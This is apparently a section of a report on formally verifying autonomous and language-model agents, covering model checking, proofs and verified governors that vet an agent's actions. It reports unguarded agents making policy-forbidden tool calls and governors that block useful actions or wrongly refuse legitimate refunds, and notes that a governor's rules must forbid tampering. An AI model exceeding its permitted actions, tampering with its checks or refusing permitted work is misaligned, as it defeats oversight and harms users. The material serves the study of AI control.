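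TLC checks the protocol without modelling how each agent decides. Where a reviewer may approve a draft or send it back, the protocol allows either choice, and TLC explores both. The result holds whichever the language model chooses, but it would also hold for a reviewer that approved every bad draft. In its checks of single agents, AJPF instead executes the agent's reasoning for each choice and lets its surroundings vary nondeterministically.

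The result also depends on the agents following the protocol, but each agent receives its verified steps as written instructions and may not follow them. A monitor blocks messages and locks that the protocol does not include, but doesn't enforce the order of steps. In a comparison on 15 tasks, 14.1 per cent of runs with verified protocols deadlocked or continued endlessly without progress, compared with 31.1 per cent of runs with unverified ones.

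Xia and colleagues also tried stricter enforcement, with a mediator that performed all message and lock operations for the agents. Across all 48 tasks, this reduced such failures from 8.8 to 4.5 per cent. But the share of runs that achieved every objective fell from 81.5 to 44.7 per cent, because the mediator could not adapt when one of the agents' tools failed unexpectedly.

### Why some tools cover so many more states

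The next table gives the largest search with a published state count for each tool that generates states individually. CAN-verify is missing because its published results give only times.

| Tool | What it explores | States | Time | States per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AJPF | A satellite agent's program | 117,554 | 38 min | about 50 |
| vGOAL translator and NuSMV | Programs of three robots and a resource manager | 45,743 | 7 h 21 min | about 2 |
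| JPF and Spin | A simulation of a flight | 28,648 | 2.5 min | about 190 |
| FDR | A hand-written model of a protocol | 1,597,190 | 9 s | about 180,000 |
| TLC | A protocol written by a language model | 7.7 million | 45 s | about 170,000 |

The first three tools run an interpreter or simulator to compute each next state. FDR and TLC work on models that contain little more than each agent's position in the protocol, the messages and the locks. Spin falls between these two groups in speed, at about 5,000 states per second on the rubbish-clearing robots, and also in the detail of its input, a restricted translation of the agents' plans. The faster tools therefore get part of their speed from leaving out the reasoning that AJPF is meant to check.

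### Proof without visiting states

Proof can cover infinitely many states. Suppose a delivery robot carries one parcel at a time, and counts the parcels it has collected (c) and delivered (d). It has three actions:

- **Pick up**, if it is carrying nothing: c goes up by 1, and the robot is now carrying a parcel.
- **Put down**, if it is carrying a parcel: d goes up by 1, and the robot is now carrying nothing.
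- **Move**: neither the counts nor the load changes.

The robot must never count more deliveries than collections (d ≤ c). The counts can increase without limit, so a search through all states would never end.

An invariant is a statement that holds in every reachable state. The usual way to prove one is to show that it holds at the start and that no action can make it false. This does not work directly for d ≤ c. If both counts are 5 and the robot is carrying a parcel, d ≤ c holds, but putting the parcel down raises d to 6. The robot can never reach that state, but d ≤ c alone does not rule it out.

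A stronger statement does, namely that c = d if the robot is carrying nothing and c = d + 1 if it is carrying a parcel. At the start, both counts are 0 and the robot is carrying nothing. Picking up a parcel leads from the first case to the second, putting it down leads back to the first, and moving doesn't change which case applies. So the stronger statement always holds, and it implies d ≤ c.

This proof needs one check for the start and one for each action, however many states there are. The hard part is finding the stronger statement. The general problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can find a proof for every correct program.

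### Proofs about GOAL agents

de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, introduced GOAL together with rules for proving properties of its agents. Alexander Birch Jensen, in *Towards Verifying a Blocks World for Teams GOAL Agent* (2021), applied rules of this kind to an actual program. (This is not the Jensen who checked the paper-writing agents.) The agent leaves a drop zone, goes to a room, moves next to a red block, picks it up, brings it back and puts it down.

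The proof uses statements of the form {φ} a {ψ}, which mean that if φ holds before action a, ψ holds afterwards. Jensen divided the task into five steps. For each step, the proof must show that every action either leaves the agent in its current situation or moves it to the next one, and that at least one action moves it to the next. The proof also assumes that every action keeps getting a turn. Together, the five steps prove that the agent eventually believes it has collected the block.

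*Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents* (Jensen, 2022) verifies a GOAL agent in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. The general framework for GOAL takes about 2,400 lines. The example agent, with five actions, takes another 1,100, which Isabelle checks in about a minute. Jensen doesn't say how long the work took, but notes that such proofs can become quite tedious to do by hand and that Isabelle's automation is not yet suited to them.

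If each of five steps requires a proof for each of five actions, there are 25 small proofs, plus one per step to show that some action makes progress. The number of proofs grows with the product of steps and actions, not exponentially. But the example gives no evidence about larger agents, because its agent passes through only six situations, which a model checker could search almost instantly. The framework's logic has no variables for numbers or objects, so it could not express the parcel counts.

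The translation into logic also loses much of the running program. Jensen translated the GOAL code partly by hand and simplified it considerably for the Isabelle version. The 2021 translation assumes that only the agent changes the world, that each action is instantaneous with a fixed outcome, and that the agent starts with complete knowledge. Jensen had to put the block's location into the program, because the agent would normally discover it on entering the room. The cruise-control agent would not fit these assumptions, because its percepts can change at any time.

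These limits apply to this framework, not to proof in general, since the collision proof behind the `safe` percept covers any number of moving cars.

### Proofs written by AI

The labour of writing machine-checked proofs has been a major obstacle, but in mathematics AI can now do much of it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written for the proof assistant Lean. On 21 November, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof,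 because the proof assistant checks each step.

Someone still has to check that the theorem is the right one to prove. The Riemann hypothesis has a short statement that mathematicians have studied for more than a century, but a theorem about a BDI agent has to include the program, the interpreter's execution rules, the assumptions about the environment, and the requirement. An error in any of these could make a correct proof irrelevant, as happened with vGOAL when the formal semantics differed from the interpreter.

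TraceFix provides some evidence that AI can reduce the work of formally verifying software. A language model wrote checkable models of 48 protocols with at most four repairs each, whereas one person spent about a year of part-time work on the map-merging protocol. The tasks differed because the language model could design its own protocols, while Luckcuck and Cardoso had to describe existing code faithfully. TraceFix also relies on exhaustive search within fixed limits, so its evidence covers the work of writing models but not proofs.

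Neither result concerns a BDI agent, and success in mathematics does not show how much easier proofs about programs have become. To prove a property of the satellite agent, an AI would have to find an invariant that all 21 plans preserve whatever percepts arrive. If it found one, the proof could cover all 34 million combinations of the agent's 25 possible facts without trying each one.

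## Does verifiability limit what an agent can do?

The BDI programs that researchers have verified are small, and there is an argument that verified agents must always be limited:

1. To verify an agent, a tool must cover everything the agent could do.
2. The amount an agent could do grows exponentially with its capability.
3. Verification tools and computers cannot keep up with exponential growth.
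4. Verified agents will therefore remain less capable than unverified ones.

The rival view is that the limit comes from today's tools. Which view is right depends partly on what "capable" means. A more capable agent may be one that handles a wider range of situations, gets better results, makes more decisions for itself, or forms plans that nobody wrote in advance. An agent can do one of these without the others. A cruise control may work on every motorway in the country but decide only when to accelerate and brake. An agent with 500 plans may make many kinds of decision without ever forming a new plan.

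### Covering behaviour without visiting it

A proof can cover an agent's states without visiting each one, as AJPF does. In *Assurance of Agent Systems*, Winikoff (2010) argues informally that a robot with seven plans will clear all the rubbish from a square grid of any size. The robot knows where the bins are and can carry a limited amount. It examines its square if it has not already done so. If it is empty-handed on a dirty square, it picks up what it can, and if it is carrying rubbish, it takes it to a bin and drops it there. Otherwise it moves to a square it knows to be dirty or, if there is none, to one it has not examined. It stops when it knows that every square is clean.

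The proof uses a number M that measures the remaining work:

M = h/2 + the sum of w over all squares

Here h is the number of units of rubbish the robot is carrying. For an examined square, w is the amount of rubbish on it. For an unexamined square, w is N + 1, where N is the largest amount on any square. The robot's actions affect M as follows:

- Examining a square replaces N + 1 with N or less, so M falls by at least 1.
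- Picking up t units takes t off the square and adds t/2 for the load, so M falls by t/2.
- Dropping h units lowers M by h/2.
- Moving leaves M unchanged, but the robot never moves twice in a row, because it goes only to squares where it will next examine, pick up or drop something.

M keeps falling by at least 0.5 and cannot go below zero, so it eventually reaches zero, when every square is clean and the robot is carrying nothing. The same proof works for any number of squares.

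Winikoff also ran the program from every starting position within small limits. The 33,600 starting positions with two squares took less than 3 seconds to run, while the 35.84 million with four squares took almost 44 minutes. Doubling the number of squares multiplied the work by about a thousand.

The runs also showed that the proof relied on two unstated assumptions, that there is at least one bin and that the robot's record of the grid is correct. If the record shows rubbish on a clean square, the robot tries to pick it up forever. If it shows a dirty square as clean, the robot finishes early and leaves the rubbish behind. A thousand random tests also found these errors, in less than half a second. Winikoff therefore recommends combining proof with testing.

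The case against verified agents assumes that covering more states always takes more work, which is false for proofs like this one.

### Does a better agent do more?

The rubbish-collecting robot handles more situations on a larger grid with the same seven plans. Winikoff also describes two ways to make it more efficient, which affect verification differently.

One improvement is for the robot to go to the nearest suitable square instead of an arbitrary one. Suppose there is one unit of rubbish on each of ten known squares, and the robot visits a bin after each pick-up. If it chooses squares arbitrarily, it can clean them in 3,628,800 orders, and a checker may encounter 1,024 different sets of squares already cleaned. If it always chooses the nearest and there are no ties, there is only one order, with 11 sets, so the better robot has far less behaviour to check. The proof still applies because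 it does not depend on which suitable square the robot chooses.

The other improvement is to have the robot keep collecting until it is full. This changes a condition in two plans, and the existing proof no longer works. On a dirty square, a half-full robot may now either pick up more or leave for a bin, and at the bin it may either drop its load or go back for more. An interpreter that chose arbitrarily could send it back and forth forever. This cannot happen if the interpreter takes the first applicable plan in the printed order, but somebody still has to notice the problem and repair the proof, which takes extra thought, though not exponentially more.

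An agent can have a very large number of possible behaviours without being very capable. If an agent has ten plans, and each plan's guard depends on three percepts that no other guard uses, there are thirty percepts and more than a billion combinations at each draw. The consequence engine has only two rules and no plans, and it required searching 65,536 combinations.

Capability and behaviour are most closely linked when "capable" means making many decisions, because each yes-or-no decision that the agent remembers can double the number of states. Actual programs may have fewer possible behaviours than the models, however. Winikoff cites an analysis that found over 10¹⁰⁰ possible behaviours for a uniform tree of goals and plans, but over 10¹¹ for a sample tree from an industrial workflow application. Even 10¹¹ behaviours are too many to test one by one, but the estimate clearly depends heavily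 on the program's structure.

### Which costs come back

Verification is slow partly because of engineering problems that developers would have to solve only once, such as the time AJPF spends simulating Java. It also slows down with every added percept or agent, because the number of states to check grows exponentially.

The premise about tools therefore holds for exhaustive search, as long as the added percepts matter and the search has to combine them. A tool that can show that a percept is irrelevant avoids the growth that percept would cause. Even when every input matters, a proof may be able to exploit a regularity. In Winikoff's grid, any square can keep the robot from finishing, but the proof covers all the squares by adding up their contributions.

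Complexity theory allows for programs that have no short proof, but a designer who wants a verifiable agent can avoid writing one. Verifiability inherently limits what an agent can do only if some tasks require such a program, or if the most useful abilities cannot be put into a form that anyone can reason about.

### What no algorithm can decide

Jilk (2016) argues in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* that verification and capability conflict. He describes an agent as a policy that maps the history of its percepts and actions to its next action. A standard of behaviour is a set of good histories, chosen so that a good action is always available. An agent meets the standard if it always takes a good action. Jilk proves that no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent, whether it meets a given standard. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's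 result about halting to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

The theorem does not rule out a proof for a particular agent, as Jilk acknowledges. An agent that never acts is easy to verify. Nor does the theorem rule out automatic methods for restricted classes of programs, such as those with finitely many states. Jilk objects on practical grounds that every change to the code requires a new proof, and that the proof for a learning agent must allow for every history it could learn from. AI that writes proofs weakens the first objection by reducing the labour, but it does not remove the second.

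His theoretical case is strongest for agents that create other agents. If a standard allows an agent to create only successors that meet the same standard, applying it requires judging arbitrary programs, which no algorithm can do in every case. An agent could restrict itself to successors it can prove acceptable, but it would then reject some harmless ones. This restriction would make the agent less capable, though it would affect few of the tasks for which people now write BDI programs.

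### Plans that nobody wrote in advance

The ordinary BDI agent cannot form its own plans. Kamali and colleagues describe the BDI approach as a framework for selecting and managing plans, with no built-in mechanism for learning or planning from first principles. Fisher, Dennis and Webster, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, leave planning and learning to future work. They hope that an agent could one day reason about a new plan to make sure it would not violate any important property.

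Suppose the cruise-control agent learns an eighth plan, to accelerate when a car comes up close behind. If the plan's guard does not require `safe`, the agent may accelerate without believing that it is safe. AJPF's result does not rule this out, because it covers only the original seven plans. The developer could run AJPF again after each new plan, but it would be quicker to accept a plan containing `accelerate` only if `accelerate` is its first step and its guard requires `safe`. Since Gwendolen tests the guard and executes the first step in the same pass, the agent could then learn any number of plans without violating the property. The developer would also have to forbid new plans from adding the belief `safe`, because such a plan could satisfy the property without making the car any safer.

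When an agent learns new plans, a verified guarantee that it will finish its task is harder to preserve than one that it will never take a prohibited action. Two new plans may each be harmless but keep undoing each other's work, so that the agent never reaches its goal, and checking each plan separately would not reveal the conflict.

Restricting the language can serve the same purpose as restricting plans. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a small programming language for agents based on language models, with a Lean proof that every program in the language satisfies an information-flow security property. The proof covers agents that generate and run their own code, without needing to predict that code, because the rules of the language apply to whatever the agent writes. It does not establish that the code performs its task well.

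Luckcuck and colleagues expect their proposed architecture for nuclear robots to work with agents that learn plans, if both the agent and the component that explains its decisions can access those plans. That access would help the robot explain what it did, but somebody would still have to verify the new plans.

### Requirements that nobody can state

A proof also needs a precise requirement, which can be hard to write. Winikoff's robot should clean the grid, but "eventually everything is clean" is too strong, because a blocked path or a shortage of fuel can make success impossible. It is also too weak, because it sets no deadline.

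Winikoff tries to fix the first problem by requiring success only where success is possible:

(I ∧ ∃A ∈ A*. [A]G) ⇒ [P]G

The formula requires that if some sequence of actions A is sure to reach the goal G from the initial situation I, then the program P must be sure to reach it too. This requirement is still too strong. Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors and the agent may open only one. Opening the right door wins the prize, but the agent cannot know which door that is, so no program could meet the requirement. A better formula would have to represent what the agent knows. To limit the time taken, Winikoff suggests requiring the robot to need at most N times the effort of the best possible solution, so the specification must define the best solution for every grid.

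Dennis and Fisher (2024) point out in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that some ethical dilemmas have no agreed solution. They also doubt that collecting the values of the people affected is enough to guarantee a correct system.

A proof about an agent can cover only stated requirements, but an agent can be built without stating every requirement. People can often recognise a good result without being able to define one, and a learning system can improve from their judgements of examples. It may therefore acquire abilities that nobody can specify, such as giving tactful advice. A program with such an ability can still be verified, but the proof must cover some other property, for example that the program never reveals private data.

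### Abilities inside neural networks

Many abilities of this kind now depend on neural networks. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a developer of the software testing tool Hypothesis argues that even a network with a few billion parameters is far too large for formal verification to establish anything useful about it. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers would simplify the task, but the conclusions might not apply to the actual network. The speaker also expects explicit software to remain worse than machine learning at what machine learning does best. If so, replacing a network with a readable program would make verification possible but sacrifice the ability itself.

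One possible solution is to extract a readable program from the network after training. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method extracted the algorithm as Python code, and the researchers then proved in Dafny that it adds any numbers correctly, including ones absent from the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example. Addition has a short algorithm and an exact definition, whereas recognising a pedestrian may have neither. The example shows that what a network learns can sometimes be turned into a provably correct program, but it provides little evidence about the abilities for which people most need networks.

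In Luckcuck and colleagues' architecture, a BDI agent makes the executive decisions, and machine learning handles only narrow functions such as classifying images. This makes the decisions inspectable, but the robot can choose only among plans that people wrote for it.

### A verified program in charge of an unverified one

Another design lets an unverified component propose actions and has a small verified program decide whether to carry them out. Jilk calls this program a deontological governor. It receives the history and the proposed action, executes the action if the rules permit it, and otherwise executes a permitted alternative.

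The guarantee is easy to prove, because the governor lets permitted proposals through and replaces any other with a permitted action. This holds whatever the other component proposes, so that component can be any size and learn in any way. The system as a whole can be far more capable than any program that AJPF could search.

The guarantee covers only the governor's rules, and only actions that pass through it. Jilk notes that the rules must also forbid tampering with the governor. The proof also does not imply that the system gets anything done. If the alternative is always to wait, and the planner keeps proposing forbidden actions, the system will wait forever. Waiting is also unsafe in some situations, such as when an aircraft is in flight.

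*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, applies a related idea to planning. The paper's agent controls an unmanned aircraft and is written in Ethan, an extension of Gwendolen. It normally uses its own plans. If none applies, or it has tried them all without success, it requests new ones from an external planner. The planner labels each plan with the ethical concerns it may violate, and the agent chooses the plan whose worst violation is least serious.

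In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail on a runway while a manned aircraft is crossing ahead. The planner offers three routes:

| Route | What it puts at risk, with severity |
|---|---|
| Turn left | The unmanned aircraft (1), runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | The unmanned aircraft (1), a person (3) |
| Continue straight on | A manned aircraft (4) |

The agent turns left. But the printed program reverses the severities, assigning 4 to damaging the unmanned aircraft and 1 to hitting the manned one. By the paper's definition, an agent with those numbers would continue straight on. This may only be a mistake in the listing, but it shows how much an agent's behavior depends on the rules given to its governor.

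The team verified a different scenario, in which another aircraft approaches head-on and does not respond normally. AJPF explored every order in which the three external plans could succeed or fail. It proved that whenever the agent's choice violates a concern, every untried plan violates a concern at least as serious. Checking each property took 21 to 25 seconds and 54 states. Similar properties would have exposed the reversed numbers in the brake scenario, because they specify the intended order separately.

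Dennis and colleagues hard-coded the plans for each scenario instead of using a real external planner, and they leave open how the approach scales. The proof also assumes that the planner's labels are correct and complete. If the planner does not label a left turn as risking a collision, the agent may turn left and still satisfy every property. Even if the agent picks the least harmful of the planner's plans, that plan may be much worse than one the planner never found.

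### What a veto costs

A governor makes a system less capable when it blocks an action that would have been useful and acceptable. The consequence engine can do this because Dennis and colleagues made it compare actions first by their effect on humans, and consider robots only to break ties. The scoring scheme they started from counts a collision as 4 and a fall into the hole as 10. If one action makes the robot bump gently into a human and another sends the robot into the hole, the engine vetoes the bump, because no benefit to the robot can compensate for any harm to a human. This order of priority, which many people would want, prevents the engine from weighing a trivial harm against a large loss.

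The results also depend on the options available to the governor. In physical trials of an earlier, unverified version with two simulated humans, the robot saved at least one of them in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent. Verifying the choice would not by itself have improved these figures, since a correct engine cannot select a rescue the robot has no time to carry out.

Recent work has measured how much verification limits language-model agents. *LEANGUARD* (2026) places a verifier between a language model and the software tools it can call. It expresses the policy in Lean and proves that the procedure for admitting calls agrees with an independent definition of the policy in temporal logic. On τ²-bench, a benchmark whose tasks include retail exchanges, unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, while guarded agents made none. When the model received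 feedback about rejected calls, its success rate did not change significantly.

This is good evidence against the claim that verified control must make an agent much worse, at least for tasks with explicit policies. It does not exclude a small loss, and the benchmark does not cover tasks where the policy itself is hard to write. The mediator that Xia and colleagues tested, by contrast, nearly halved the share of runs that achieved every objective. It could not adapt when a tool failed, whereas *LEANGUARD* lets the model correct a rejected call, or has Lean compute a correction and prove it admissible. How much a veto hurts performance seems to depend heavily on what the system can do next.

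The agent in *VReAct* (2026) returns either an answer that passed specified checks or an abstention with a reason. According to its pilot study, a few hundred lines of ordinary code mainly made the agent stop for a stated reason, and also made it somewhat more accurate. This finding is limited to short tasks of one type and models of one level of ability. Abstaining loses a result only when the answer was right and the checks could not confirm it.

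### Who writes the policy

A governor needs rules that cover the task, and writing them by hand limits how many tasks it can supervise. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to generate rules from written instructions and tool descriptions, and a critic to check them. The rules are in Cedar, a policy language that a separate program can enforce. On a benchmark of medical tasks, the generated rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded rules did. *VeriGuard* (2025) generates a policy program and formal conditions from a request in ordinary language, proves that the program meets the conditions, and checks each action before the agent carries it out.

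The proof in such a system shows that the policy program meets its formal conditions, but those conditions may not match what the person meant. If the language model misreads "refund only unopened goods" as "refund only unused goods", the proof may succeed and the agent will still refuse legitimate refunds or grant improper ones.

Long policies can also contain mistakes that nobody notices. The benchmark policy in *Tether* (2026) has 24 rules and many lists of exceptions. A user can state a simpler property that the whole policy should guarantee, such as protection of a secret. A language model then tries either to prove the property in Lean, by induction on the sequence of actions, or to find a sequence that violates it. The induction covers sequences of any length, which an exhaustive search of individual sequences could never do. The language model thus reduces the work of verifying a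 policy that limits what an AI agent may do.

### Correct choices and good outcomes

The value of this kind of verification depends on whether a guarantee about an agent's choices is enough. Fisher, Dennis and Webster argue that such a guarantee is the right target for an autonomous system's decision-maker. They observe that this kind of agent rarely bases a choice on a sensor's exact value and usually responds to yes-or-no alerts, such as whether a value has passed a threshold. Its choices therefore form a discrete space that a tool can explore, even though their physical effects do not. The central requirement is that the agent never intends something it believes will lead to a bad outcome.

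Some researchers compare a BDI agent to a human pilot. Certification normally assumes that a pilot with the right information will try to keep the aircraft safe, though nobody can inspect the pilot's mind to prove it. A verifier can inspect a BDI agent's reasoning, and can therefore distinguish an accident caused by false beliefs from one that the agent knowingly chose. On this view, a verifiable agent offers assurance about its decisions that a more capable but opaque decision-maker cannot.

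Jilk objects that such a guarantee may be empty. He imagines a component that can output only "good" or "bad", and whose developers prove that it always outputs "good". The rest of the system could still do anything. He grants that the approach of Fisher and colleagues has more content, but says it verifies intentions and leaves out the hard part, which is how the system interprets its percepts and carries out its actions. This is partly unfair, because AJPF can also check which actions an agent performs, as it did for `accelerate`. But Jilk is right that a guarantee is worth little if the verified component doesn't control much of what matters.

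Winikoff recommends that developers assess the risks of the whole system and support each safety claim with suitable evidence, of which formal proof is only one kind. He cites an analysis of roughly 1,100 computer-related accidental deaths up to 1992, which attributed over 90 per cent to faulty interaction between people and computers and no more than 3 per cent to software bugs. Checking programs against their specifications would have prevented few of these deaths. The figures predate modern autonomous systems, in which software makes some of the decisions that operators used to make, so the share caused by software errors could now be higher, but Winikoff's recommendation does not depend on the exact share.

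### Guarantees about the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want guarantees about an AI system's effects as well as its choices. They propose three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that provides evidence that the system meets the specification according to the model. The evidence may be a complete proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that improves with more computation. They argue that systems with these guarantees could still compete with systems that have none.

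The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that, even with a world model, somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. The essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* develops the same criticism. It notes that the software checks for NASA's Perseverance rover covered program errors but not the physical landing, and it cites an analysis attributing only about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software. It also argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a human body for years, when one of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered a single minimal cell for 20 minutes.

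One reader commented on the essay that its argument targets a stronger claim than the proposals need. A machine that provably cannot produce certain known pathogens would be useful, and proving this would not require a simulation of the body. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow probability bounds and models that deliberately overestimate what could go wrong, so they do not need a perfect copy of the world. But the objection that somebody must justify the model still stands.

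Overestimating the dangers reduces what an agent can do. Suppose two cars travel at 30 metres per second, the follower reacts in half a second, and the car in front can brake at 9 metres per second squared. If the follower can brake at 5, it needs 105 metres to stop and the car in front needs 50, so a safe gap is 55 metres. If the model must allow for worn tyres that reduce the follower's braking to 3, the gap rises to 115 metres. A governor that enforced this gap would block many manoeuvres that are safe for a car with good tyres. A reliable measurement of the tyres would allow most of those manoeuvres without changing the planner or the proof, but somebody would have to establish that the measurement is reliable.
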